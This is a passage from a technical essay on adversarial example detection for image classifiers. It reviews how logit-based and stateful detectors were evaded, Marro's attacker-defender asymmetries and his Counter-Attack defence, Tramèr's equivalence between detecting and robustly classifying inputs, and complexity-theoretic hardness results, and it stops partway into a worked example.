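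The local-dimension detector came out the following year and did no better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that the detector missed adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence, even though the attack hadn't targeted it. Raghuram and colleagues later found that the detector performed poorly in almost all of their tests.

"The odds are odd" (2019) presents a detector that examines the logits, the raw scores a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Adding noise to an adversarial example tends to shift the logits back towards the true class. Like the noise test in Yu and colleagues' detector, this one looks for inputs that noise affects unusually strongly. Its reported detection rate for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 was 99%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

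Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, evaded a detector that checks how noise changes an image's logits. For each class, they computed the average logits of ordinary images, with and without noise. They then changed an image until its logits, with and without noise, were as close as possible to the averages for the wrong class. This attack penalises feature distance and needs no separate term for the label, because matching the average logits for ostriches, for example, also gives "ostrich" the highest score.

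They tested this "logit mimicry" on the original statistical test and on a small neural network that they had trained to spot unusual logits. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%, with a moderate amount of noise:

| Attack | Statistical test | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 99.9% | 100% |
| Aims for a wrong label that survives noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
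| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The middle row shows the defence-aware attack that the test's designers had suggested. A defender who tried only that attack would have greatly overestimated the detectors' robustness. Against mimicry, both detectors flagged a smaller share of adversarial examples than of ordinary images. This is unsurprising, because the attack aims for the average logits of a class, and few real images come that close to them.

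This excessive typicality may itself make the mimicry examples detectable. When Hosseini and colleagues trained a new detector on them, it caught 62.7%. They then added the new detector's output to the attacker's loss, and the detection rate fell to 1.7%. After they had attacked the detector and retrained it on the results 25 times, the final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those built against it. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. A test of one network on one dataset can't establish that, but it does show that retraining on past attacks gave this detector almost no protection against the next one.

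## Does the attacker or the defender know more?

Marro holds in his thesis that, as a general rule, an attacker can always learn more about a defence than the defender can learn about the attacker (Asymmetry 1). But he proposes that Counter-Attack is an exception (Asymmetry 7), because its search always runs on the true model, while an attacker has a perfect copy at best.

### Why attackers usually learn more

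The argument for Asymmetry 1 is based on timing. A model has to exist before anyone can attack it, so an attacker can study it first, for example by sending ordinary queries and training a substitute on the answers. The defender has to guess what future attacks will look like. Checking every input within the radius takes too much computation, so many defenders check only for the kinds of input they expect, and a later attacker can produce a different kind. Updating the defence doesn't help for long, because the next attacker will see the update too. Marro and Lombardi (2023) make the claim more cautiously, listing this as one of several factors that may favour the attacker but have yet to be formally described.

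One way to measure how much the attacker gains from secrecy is to model the contest as a game of incomplete information, as Zeng, Chen and colleagues do in *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*. Their defender has two tests. The first adds noise to an image, removes it, and flags the image if the label changes. It works best against weak attacks, which leave the image near the decision boundary. The second checks for statistical traces of tampering and works best against strong attacks. The attacker chooses an attack strength, and the defender chooses how to divide a fixed allowance of false alarms between the tests.

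With an allowance of 3%, the defender caught 36% of Carlini-Wagner examples on ImageNet when both sides knew which attack was in use, and 20% when the defender knew only that it was one of four equally likely methods. The true gap may be larger, because Zeng and colleagues trained the second test on a mixture of attacks, and a defender who knew the method could have trained it on that method alone.

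But defenders can also learn about attackers. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) tried to infer from observed attacks what the attacker believes about the model, what changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker's goal is. They proved that, for linear models, an attack never determines all three. For example, if the model uses the linear rule 3a + 4b − 5, an attacker who knows the weights and can move equally easily in any direction will push the input in the direction (−3, −4). An attacker who wrongly believes that both weights are 1 will push in the same direction if b is easier to change than a by the right amount.

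The defender may not need to tell these two apart. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the method recovered almost nothing about what the attacker believed, yet training against the inferred attacker gave 95–97% of the benefit of training against the real one. In a test on the attacker's goal, it gave 72–105% of the benefit, while a defender with the same background information who had seen no attacks got 15–20%.

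These results don't overturn Asymmetry 1. Choi and colleagues used only linear and polynomial models, and assumed that the defender knew the general form of the attacker and had the original of every altered input. Even perfect knowledge of the attacker raised the probability that the classifiers assigned to the true class by only 0.02 to 0.065. A real defender can also study only the attacks that someone has noticed, which leaves out the ones that got past the detector.

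Counter-Attack avoids the problem when it uses an exact search and no buffer. It then uses no information about attackers, so an attacker gains nothing by being unpredictable.

### The other asymmetries and the guidelines

Marro lists five more advantages for the attacker:

| Asymmetry | The defender's position | The attacker's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Data | Usually needs samples of genuine inputs | Needs only the input to be changed |
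| 3. Objective | Has to keep the model accurate | Doesn't care about accuracy |
| 4. Input space | Has to protect every input that might arrive | Works on one input at a time |
| 5. Success condition | Has to secure every nearby input | Needs a single exception |
| 6. Constraint | Has to preserve one particular label | Can often accept any other label |

MagNet, a defence that learns what genuine inputs look like, shows how the need for data can hurt the defender. Its model of genuine inputs was imperfect, and Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet by searching for misclassified inputs that MagNet accepted as genuine.

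To remove these advantages, Marro proposes four guidelines:

1. The defence should use no information from outside the model. This deals with Asymmetries 1 and 2.
2. It should not have to take the model's ordinary accuracy into account, or else it should let the defender choose the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This deals with Asymmetry 3.
3. It should do its work once the input has arrived, so that it has only that input to protect. This deals with Asymmetry 4.
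4. It should not have to solve a problem with stricter conditions than the attacker's. This deals with Asymmetries 5 and 6.

Marro then rates 45 published defences against the guidelines and records which ones attackers had broken by 2022. Defences that follow more of the guidelines did not survive more often, as they should have if the guidelines protected them. Attackers had broken four of the five defences that follow three guidelines (two of those four only partially) and six of the eight that follow none. One of the two survivors that follow none is adversarial training, which Marro describes as one of the few consistently effective defences.

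Following the first guideline on its own works no better. Only two of the 45 defences follow it, Defensive Dropout and Mixup Inference. Defensive Dropout, which switches off random units in the network, was partially broken. Tramèr and colleagues broke Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it and follows every guideline except the second. (That rating seems generous, since the other images have to come from outside the model.) They also broke Yu and colleagues' detector, which follows every guideline except the first.

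This is weak evidence in either direction. The groups are tiny, and a defence may have survived because nobody had attacked it seriously. Marro expects that three of the eight unbroken defences would be broken by the same approach that broke similar ones. None of the 45 defences follows all four guidelines, so the ratings can't show how well a defence that does would hold up. Marro says Counter-Attack is such a defence. The ratings do suggest that the guidelines are more useful for deciding where to look for weaknesses than for predicting which defences will last.

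### Does Counter-Attack reverse the advantage?

Asymmetry 7 is the claim that the attacker's search has at most as much information about the target model as the detector's search. Marro grants that this doesn't make the detector impossible to fool, but says it gives the defender a reasonable advantage. The argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

**The detector searches the true model.** This holds for any defender who runs their own classifier. A company that rents a classifier and can only query it would have to run its counter-attacks with black-box access, and would have no advantage over an attacker with the same access.

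**The attacker's copy can't be better than the original, but it can be equally good.** An attacker with white-box access has the same weights and can compute the same gradients, so Asymmetry 7 gives the defender no advantage in the white-box tests that researchers usually require.

Less information doesn't necessarily mean less success. In the earlier example on a line, both sides know the score function exactly, yet the detector's search still goes the wrong way because of how it uses the function. An imperfect copy can also be enough for an attacker, because many adversarial examples transfer from one model to another.

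An attacker with a copy of the classifier and the detector can rehearse, testing 10,000 candidates in private and submitting only the one that passes. The real detector sees a single input and has to judge it quickly. If the detector starts its search from random points, the attacker can only estimate a candidate's chance of passing. A candidate that passes 90 of 100 rehearsals will probably pass the real test about nine times in ten.

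The premise that only information about the model matters is the weakest, because the attacker also knows the original input. If an attack succeeds within the radius, the submitted input is close to the boundary, and by the symmetry argument the original input proves this. Checking the proof takes two passes through the classifier and one distance measurement. The attacker has this proof from the start, while a heuristic detector has to find it, or an equivalent, among an enormous number of nearby inputs.

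Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, offer a more precise way to compare what two sides know. They say that one source of information dominates another if someone who has the first can quickly compute the second. A model's weights dominate its scores, and the scores dominate the label. Some sources, such as the weights and the original input, are not comparable because nobody can compute either one from the other.

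When the weights are private, each side knows something the other lacks, so neither simply knows more. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, the detector's program, the submitted input and the original. The detector has all of these except the original, so its only possible advantage is whatever the defender has kept private.

### Keeping the weights private

Secrecy alone does little against an attacker who can send queries. In *Counter-Samples*, Bokobza and Mirsky (2024) ran ten black-box attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Seven changed the label of every image the network had classified correctly, and the other three failed on 2% to 15% of those images.

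An attacker who can't send many queries can still transfer attacks from a substitute model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published attacks and found that information about the target model makes an especially large difference, but that attacks without it can be almost as potent if the attacker knows the training data or the training process. Keeping the weights private does sometimes help a detector a good deal. Kaya and colleagues' distribution-matching examples, for instance, transferred poorly.

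Private weights are more useful if the defender also computes with them. Bokobza and Mirsky tested a defence that comes close to putting Asymmetry 7 into practice, since the defender can compute gradients on the true model and the attacker can only send queries. The defence adds random noise to each query, then takes up to ten gradient steps that make the image more like the class the network already assigns to it. The network classifies the altered image and returns the result. An attacker who compares the scores of neighbouring images to find the boundary therefore gets scores for images other than the ones they sent.

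On CIFAR-10, this raised the failure rate of an attack called NES from 0% to 76%. Across the seven attacks that had always succeeded, the failure rate averaged 68%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.1% to 91.2%.

The defence has an obvious weak point, though, because it pushes each image towards the class the network currently assigns it. Once an attacker has crossed the boundary, the defence pushes the image further into the wrong class. An attacker who knows this can take larger steps to try to cross early. Doubling the step size of NES cut its failure rate from 76% to 47%, and multiplying it by ten cut the rate to 20%. Bokobza and Mirsky write that their method still does better than the alternatives, but in their results at the largest step size, the attack failed slightly more often against plain Gaussian noise, at 22%. On ImageNet, doubling the step size reduced the failure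 rate from 66% to 38%, but multiplying it by ten raised the rate to 76%.

The defender's gradients also gave no clear benefit against attacks that use only the final label. HopSkipJump, one such attack, failed on 48.5% of the CIFAR-10 images with the full defence and on 48.4% with Gaussian noise alone. This is expected, since the gradient steps don't move the decision boundary. Access to the true model did help the defender mislead attackers who relied on scores.

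### Choosing at random for each input

If the defender makes a random choice when the input arrives, an attacker can't know it in advance, even with white-box access. In the game Zeng and colleagues analysed, the defender's best strategy against the Carlini-Wagner attack was to give the whole false-alarm allowance to the test for traces 67% of the time and to the noise test the other 33%. If the defender always made the same choice, an attacker who knew it could pick the attack strength against which that choice works worst.

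Random noise in the input gives more limited protection. In Bokobza and Mirsky's tests on CIFAR-10 images, uniform noise raised the failure rate of the SignHunter attack from 0% to 31%. When the attacker sent each query ten times and averaged the answers, the failure rate dropped to about 1%. Against the defence that combines noise with gradient steps, averaging only lowered the failure rate from 65% to 55%. The tests allowed the attacker ten times as many queries for averaging, which might attract attention in a real system.

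If Counter-Attack starts its searches from random points, an attacker with a copy of it has to find an input that passes from most of those points. An attacker who can resubmit an input can use one that passes less often. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of passing, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Randomness therefore works better if the detector also keeps a record of the inputs it has rejected.

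### Using a secret key

A defender can instead choose a secret once and keep it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses a fixed string of secret bits. The attacker in its threat model knows the classifier, the code that extracts the features and how the bits enter the calculation, but not the bits themselves, and has to treat them as a random draw:

p(b) = average over m of Π Bernoulli(bⱼ; p_m)

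The attacker has a short list of probabilities p_m and assumes that the defender picked one of them and that each bit bⱼ is 1 with that probability.

The attacker doesn't need to guess the secret string, only to find an input that passes with it. Guessing a long string is hopeless, since 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ strings, but if some input would pass with 80% of the likely strings, the secret stops the attacker only one time in five. The protection a string gives therefore depends on how strongly it affects the detector's verdict, and its length is a poor guide to that.

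Borji's attack on the Mahalanobis detector succeeded without the detector's parameters, which shows that secrecy can fail when the verdict depends only weakly on the secret. The best result in favour of keys is a theorem by Garg and colleagues from 2020, cited by Marro and Lombardi, that requiring a valid cryptographic signature on each input can stop attackers with limited computing power. The key makes a large difference to the verdict in that setting because an input without a valid signature doesn't count. But many classifiers have to accept photographs from people who have no way to sign them.

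The attacker may also learn something about a fixed key each time the detector accepts or flags an input. The key could then fail Carlini and colleagues' conditions for an acceptable secret.

### Remembering past queries

Black-box attacks usually send many similar images, so a defender who keeps a history of queries can look for such sequences. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several ways of doing this. One detector counts the queries from each account for which the classifier's two highest probabilities are almost equal, which suggests that the queries lie near the decision boundary. However, an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably close to success already. Detectors that look for similar images can raise false alarms on harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera.

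Blacklight, a defence of this second kind, compares compact fingerprints of the queries. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023). Attackers could send up to 5,000 queries and had to produce a particular wrong label with an L2 change of at most 3. HopSkipJump succeeded in all 100 test cases without a defence, but in only 15% against Blacklight. OARS, a version designed to evade Blacklight, reached 50%, and a version that used reinforcement learning to adjust the attack's settings reached 78%. The same kind of learning raised the success rate of a different attack, BAGS, from 0% to 98%.

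OARS was designed to use Blacklight's rejections as a guide, and Counter-Attack gives attackers a similar signal, because each flag reveals that the input's corrected distance is within the radius. To avoid giving attackers this kind of signal, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a defence that never openly rejects a query. If a query seems too similar to the last one identified as part of an attack, the defence returns the classifier's second choice of label. It learns the similarity threshold. This would be a poor fit for Counter-Attack on a classifier that isn't very robust, because every genuine image near the boundary would also get the wrong label.

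When the learned defence had trained only against a different attacker, it did no better than Blacklight against OARS, which still succeeded in 50% of cases. After the defence trained against OARS itself, the attack's success rate fell to 5%, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a defender can gain from knowing about a specific attacker.

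That gain lasts only as long as the attacker doesn't adapt. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which each side sees only part of what the other is doing. If one side keeps a fixed strategy, the other can learn the best response to it. When both sides kept learning, HopSkipJump succeeded in 23% of the CIFAR-10 cases in the attacker's best run and in 1% in the defender's best run. On MNIST, the attacker's best result was 36%. The outcome therefore depended heavily on how well each side learned, though the attacker never regained the 100% success rate possible without a defence. They assumed that only one attack was under way at a time, which makes the defender's task easier.

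A query history might give Counter-Attack the proof it otherwise has to search for. HopSkipJump repeatedly uses binary search to find the boundary, so it sends pairs of images that lie close together and get different labels. If the detector stored these images, it could compare each new input with them before starting its own search, and flag the input if a stored image within the radius had a different label. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it would not help against an attacker who develops the attack on a private copy.

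## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying the input correctly?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are equivalent up to a factor of two in the perturbation radius, if computing time is ignored. Many designers of detectors had assumed that detection was easier, because a detector can refuse an input without working out what it shows.

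He treats the classifier and its detector as one system that answers each input with a label or a refusal. The system is robust at a genuine input x if it gives x its true label and, for every input within ε of x, either gives that same label or refuses. Refusing x itself counts as an error, so a system that refuses everything is not robust. The system's robust accuracy with detection is the share of genuine inputs at which it is robust.

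### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose such a system has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at radius ε. Tramèr shows how to build from it a classifier that never refuses and is robust for at least 90% of genuine inputs at radius ε/2. Given an input x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it refuses, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
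3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂, and the original system is robust at x. The search always finds an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the original system correctly labels every accepted input within ε of x.

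Suppose a detector on a number line has a radius of 2, and the original input is at 0 with the label "no". The detector accepts inputs between −0.3 and 0.3 as "no", refuses those between 0.3 and 2.5, and accepts those above 2.5 as "yes". An attacker with a radius of 1 submits 0.9, which the detector refuses. The new classifier searches between −0.1 and 1.9, finds accepted inputs only below 0.3, and correctly answers "no". If the attacker could reach 1.6, the search would extend to 2.6 and might return "yes".

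Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody would deploy this classifier, since searching for an accepted input is as intractable on a deep network as an exact attack. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Any proof that robust classifiers need a certain amount of data, or must give up some accuracy, therefore also applies to detectors at twice the radius. (Tramèr's text gives half the radius for the accuracy result, but his theorem implies twice.)

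### The midpoint argument

The opposite direction starts with a classifier that is correct at x and locally robust within radius r of x, and adds an exact detector that flags any input with a differently classified input within r. This is exact Counter-Attack without a buffer.

Suppose an attacker submits a misclassified input x' within 2r of x. The midpoint m = (x + x')/2 lies within r of both. Because m is within r of x, the classifier gives m the same answer as x. The classifier gives x' a different answer, and m is within r of x', so the detector flags x'.

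Counter-Attack's basic guarantee covers changes of up to r from any original input. If the classifier is also robust within r of the original, the same detector covers changes of up to 2r. With r = 4/255, an attacker who changes every pixel of such an input by 8/255 gets either the correct label or a flag. More generally, a classifier that is robust within s of the original and a detector with radius r together cover changes of up to s + r, by the same straight-line reasoning as in the larger-change attack.

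The argument works only if a midpoint exists, and pixels in 8-bit images can take only whole brightness levels. Under L∞ this is not a problem when r is a whole number of levels. If a pixel goes from 100 to 107, the midpoint is 103.5, and rounding it to 103 or 104 keeps it within 4 levels of both values. But with r = 3.5/255, a pixel that changes by 7 levels has no whole level within 3.5 of both values, since the closest split is 3 and 4. No valid image is then close enough to both ends, and the guarantee holds only up to 6/255.

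Restricting images to whole brightness levels causes a bigger problem under L2 distance. Changing four pixels by one level each gives a distance of √4 = 2 levels, but no valid image lies within 1 level of both the original and the changed image. The closest valid image to both changes two of the four pixels and is √2, or about 1.41, levels from each. A defender can avoid the problem by also requiring robustness at fractional brightness values and letting the detector search them, since the network can process these values even if no image file contains them.

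Tramèr states this theorem for any metric, but his proof assumes that a midpoint exists. Constructing a classifier from a detector needs only the triangle inequality, so it also works on a grid. Neither result applies directly to adversarial patches, because patch size (the number of neighbouring pixels covered) isn't a metric.

### Where the doubling breaks down

A detector that uses a heuristic search may not find the midpoint or any other differently classified input, even though the midpoint still exists. The farther x' is from the boundary, the less the detector has to overestimate that distance for an attack to succeed, so the risk is greatest at the outer edge of the doubled range. Suppose r is 4/255 and x is 4.1/255 from the boundary. An input x' that is 8/255 from x can be up to 3.9/255 from the boundary, so a 5% overestimate is enough for the detector to accept it.

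A lower bound on the distance keeps the full guarantee here too, but it also causes the same extra false alarms. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a robustness check sound if it approves only inputs at which the classifier is locally robust. The midpoint shows that the classifier isn't locally robust at x', so a sound check can't approve it.

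The doubling also fails if the classifier isn't robust at x. If x is only 1/255 from the boundary, the exact detector with r = 4/255 flags x itself and protects only against changes of up to 5/255. An attacker allowed changes of up to 8/255 may reach a misclassified input as far as 7/255 from the boundary, and the detector would accept that input.

Tramèr's definition counts false alarms against the system. The detector he constructs has an accuracy on unaltered inputs equal to the original classifier's robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 classifier he cites, trained without extra data, had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, which is an upper estimate because it comes from running attacks. Adding an exact detector would give a robust accuracy with detection of at least 79% at 8/255, but the system would mislabel or refuse about 21% of unaltered images. Mangal and colleagues argue that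 this loss isn't inevitable, since a classifier can in theory be both accurate and robust if inputs with different labels are far enough apart.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the equivalence to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. If designers claim a certain robust accuracy with detection at ε, they also imply that someone could build a classifier with the same robust accuracy at ε/2. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one he knew of. The table gives six of his comparisons:

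| Detector | Dataset and norm | Claimed, with detection | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST, L∞ | 98% at 0.5 | 94% |
| Local dimension | MNIST, L2 | 99% at 4.2 | 72% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10, L2 | 56% at 4.0 | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 81% at 20/255 | 59% |
| The odds are odd | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 66% at 8/255 | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | ImageNet, L∞ | 7% at 26/255 | 5% |

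Where designers reported only error rates, he subtracted all of them from 100%. JTLA's designers reported a false positive rate of 20%, a missed-attack rate of up to 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5%, which leaves 56%. This calculation counts some errors twice, so it may understate the robustness the designers claimed.

Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or their figures were too high. Tramèr thinks the second is far more likely, because most of them had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. JTLA's designers did test a defence-aware attack, but on MNIST they allowed L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often just submit the other image.

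The check can expose implausible claims, but a claim that passes may still be false. "The odds are odd" passes, and Yu and colleagues' detector exceeds the benchmark by only two percentage points, even though attackers had already evaded both detectors.

Certified systems are a better test of the factor of two, because their figures are proven. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255. At double those radii, they reached 33% and 32%. The close match could partly be a coincidence, since the two systems used different methods and better ones may exist.

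### Could computing time make detection a shortcut?

Suspicion of these detectors depends on the premise that unlimited computing time to classify each input wouldn't make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr can't prove this, but he gives two reasons to believe it. First, other researchers had proved that, for one artificial task, robust classification needs more data no matter how much computation is available. Second, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising to new images.

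In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct tasks for which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is provably stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model with the same training budget. But these are generative tasks, in which a question can have many valid answers, so the result doesn't show that extra computation would help an image classifier.

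Tramèr's theorem also doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast robust classifier exists. Detection might therefore save computing time, but it can't make up for a lack of data or for a classifier whose boundary is close to genuine inputs.

Even so, a factor of two can be useful. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers of the time had a robust accuracy of about 67% at 8/255, compared with 79% at 4/255. If computing time were no obstacle, letting the system refuse inputs could therefore add around 12 percentage points at 8/255, though it would also refuse some genuine images.

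### Classifiers trained to reject

Some researchers train classifiers with an option to reject inputs. *ATRO* (2020) combined adversarial training with a fixed penalty c for each rejection, where a wrong label has a penalty of 1. With two possible labels, c must be below 1/2, or rejecting would be no better than guessing, which has an average penalty of 1/2. If c is zero, the system can avoid all penalties by rejecting every input.

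Tramèr's definition penalises a detector for rejecting unaltered inputs but not for rejecting altered ones, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a detector can therefore score well despite a serious flaw. They tested CCAT, a method that trains a network to have low confidence in adversarial examples, on MNIST with changes of up to 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But changes of at most 0.02 were enough to make it reject 99.3% of the test images. An attacker who only wanted to stop the system from working, for example by making a self-driving car reject a speed-limit sign, would almost always succeed.

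Chen and colleagues therefore penalise rejecting small changes more heavily than rejecting large ones. They also generalise the midpoint argument to unequal radii. Suppose every genuine input is correctly classified and lies more than 6/255 from the decision boundary, and the detector rejects any input within 2/255 of that boundary. The system then correctly labels every input changed by up to 4/255, and either rejects or correctly labels those changed by up to 8/255. A larger rejection radius would raise the 8/255 limit but lower the 4/255 limit.

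Their own defence, CPR, runs projected gradient descent on each input and rejects it if the label changes. This is close to Counter-Attack with one heuristic search and no buffer. On CIFAR-10, they set the detector's radius to 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, so that it would reject only about 5% of correctly classified, unaltered images. Keeping false alarms this low required a radius far below the 4/255 in the earlier example.

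Their attack looks for an input where the classifier confidently gives the same wrong label to both the input and the point where the detector's search ends. Against their full set of attacks, with changes of up to 8/255, an adversarially trained network with CPR had a robust accuracy with detection of 56.7%, compared with 50.0% when low-confidence inputs were rejected instead. With changes of up to 16/255, the figure for CPR fell to 17.1%.

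CPR is the closest thing to a published defence-aware test of heuristic Counter-Attack, but it doesn't show how often the search missed a nearby boundary. The attacker could move an input by nearly six times the detector's radius, and so could often evade detection by moving it deep into the region of a wrong label, where the detector would have accepted it even with an exact search.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender retrains the classifier on the incoming inputs, without their labels, before answering. The midpoint argument doesn't carry over directly, because it needs a classifier that is robust everywhere within r of x, and transduction guarantees robustness only around particular points. The paper therefore uses a point one third of the way from x to x'. If the classifier is correct and robust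 within ε/3 of that point, and the detector's radius is also ε/3, the region around that point meets the detector's region around x', and the system either labels x' correctly or rejects it. But the defender doesn't know where that point is, so the learner has to find a classifier that is robust around every candidate, and may not find one.

The practical version replaces the exact check with projected gradient descent, so the proof no longer applies. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the reported robust accuracy is 44.8% for adversarial training alone, 63.4% with rejection added, and 73.9% with rejection and transduction. The 63.4% figure is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with rejection under the same type of attack, and the main text doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, rejection alone added only one percentage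 point.

Palumbo and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their 73.9% is below the 79% implied by Tramèr's theorem. But the 79% comes from the best classifier then available, and they used a small network whose robust accuracy at 8/255 was more than 20 percentage points below the best. Comparing their result with the robust accuracy of a similar small network at 4/255 would be a much stricter check.

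## Is fooling the detector computationally harder than running it?

Fooling the detector is computationally harder than running it in the worst case, provided that the detector uses an exact search, the attacker is allowed to make changes larger than the detector's radius, and a widely believed conjecture holds. Marro and Lombardi prove this, but their proof relies on original inputs that the detector would flag before anyone attacked them.

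### "Is there" and "for all"

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how fast the solving time grows with the size of the input. P contains those solvable in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Computing a network's label for an image is in P because it takes one pass through the network.

NP contains problems of the form "is there an x such that...?", where anyone who is given a suitable x can check it in polynomial time. The standard example is whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take

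(u or v) and (not u or not v)

which is true when exactly one of u and v is true. Setting u to true and v to false shows that the answer is yes. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to consider, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

coNP contains the opposite questions, of the form "is it the case for all x that...?". Here a single counterexample shows that the answer is no.

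Questions in Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two P") combine the two forms, as in "is there an x such that, for all y, ...?" For example, suppose one player sets u, an opponent who has seen that choice then sets v, and we ask whether the first player can guarantee that the formula is false. With the formula above, the first player can't, because the opponent can always pick the opposite of u. With the formula "u and v", the first player can do it by setting u to false. Knowing the right x no longer allows a quick check, because confirming that it works means answering a "for all" question.

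A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. To prove completeness, researchers usually take a problem they already know to be complete and translate it into the new one. This translation is called a reduction.

P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the lowest levels of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Complexity theorists conjecture that all the levels are different. Nobody has proved even that P differs from NP, but few experts doubt it. If the conjecture is right, even a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly couldn't solve every Σ₂ᵖ problem in polynomial time.

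### Turning a formula into an attack

Marro and Lombardi's first result is that deciding whether an attack within ε exists against an undefended ReLU classifier is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because checking a proposed altered input x' takes one pass through the network and one distance measurement.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they build a ReLU network for each logical formula. For the formula above, the image has two pixels, one for u and one for v. The original is (½, ½) and the L∞ radius is ½, so the attacker can reach every point with both pixels between 0 and 1. A pixel above ½ stands for "true" and any other value for "false". The network outputs 0 at the original. At every other point, it outputs 1 if the pixels' truth values make the formula true and 0 if they make it false.

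At (0.9, 0.2), u is true and v is false, so the network outputs 1 and the attack succeeds. If no assignment of truth values made the formula true, the network would output 0 everywhere and no attack would exist. A fast method for deciding whether an attack exists in every case would therefore also decide whether any given formula can be made true.

The network has to do this logic using only sums and ReLUs. Marro and Lombardi assume that inputs have finite precision, so there is a smallest gap μ between different values, and they use the function

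step(z) = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ)) / μ

which is 0 when z is at most 0 and 1 when z is at least μ. Suppose all pixel values are multiples of 0.1 and z is the pixel value minus 0.5. A pixel at 0.5 gives 0, and a pixel at 0.9 gives (0.4 − 0.3)/0.1 = 1. "Not a" is 1 − a, and similar steps test whether a + b reaches 2 (for "and") or exceeds 0 (for "or"). The printed formula for "or" outputs 1 even when a and b are both 0, but applying the step function above to a + b corrects it.

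Exact Counter-Attack runs this same kind of attack on every input. Deciding whether it flags an input is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether it accepts one is coNP-complete.

### Finding robust weights

A designer who trains a network to be robust faces a different problem, which is deciding whether there are weights that keep the answer the same for all inputs within ε of x. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single x.

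Their reduction turns u into a weight that the designer sets to 0 or 1, while v remains a pixel that the attacker controls. With the "exactly one" formula, neither choice of weight makes the network robust, because the attacker can make the formula true by setting v to the opposite value. With "u and v", the network is robust if the designer sets the weight to 0, because the formula is then false whatever the attacker does.

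They offer this as a possible explanation for why attackers so often break defences that rely on training. But the difficulty in the proof comes from restrictions on the weights. If the designer could set every weight freely, setting them all to zero would give a network with the same answer for every input, which is robust and useless. The theorem avoids this by supplying a test of which weights count as valid. (The printed statement says that validity "implies" robustness, which any invalid set of weights would satisfy. It should say "and", as the proof does.)

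Requiring the network to be accurate would also rule out the useless solution. Marro's thesis extends the theorem to training with a limit on the loss, but the proof sets the loss to zero for all weights, so the hardness does not depend on accuracy. Neither version of the theorem shows that accuracy and robustness are hard to combine on a realistic task.

### Where "for all" enters the attack on Counter-Attack

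An attacker who wants to get past exact Counter-Attack needs an input x' that changes the answer and has no differently classified input near it. Write ε' for the attacker's radius and ε for the detector's. The question is whether

there is an x' within ε' of x such that f(x') ∈ C(x) and, for all x'' within ε of x', f(x'') = f(x')

The attacker chooses an input x' to which the classifier f assigns a label in C(x), the set of labels the attacker would accept. The detector then searches for an x'' that exposes x'. If ε' is at most ε, the original input x exposes x', so the attacker can never evade the detector. For ε' above ε, Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether the attacker can evade the detector is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

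In the reduction, each pixel must encode one variable for each side. Whether the pixel's value is above or below ½ sets u, and its position within that half of the scale sets v. The detector's search can then change v, but it cannot change u without crossing ½.

The table shows this for a single pixel that starts at ½, with ε = 0.3 and ε' = 0.5.

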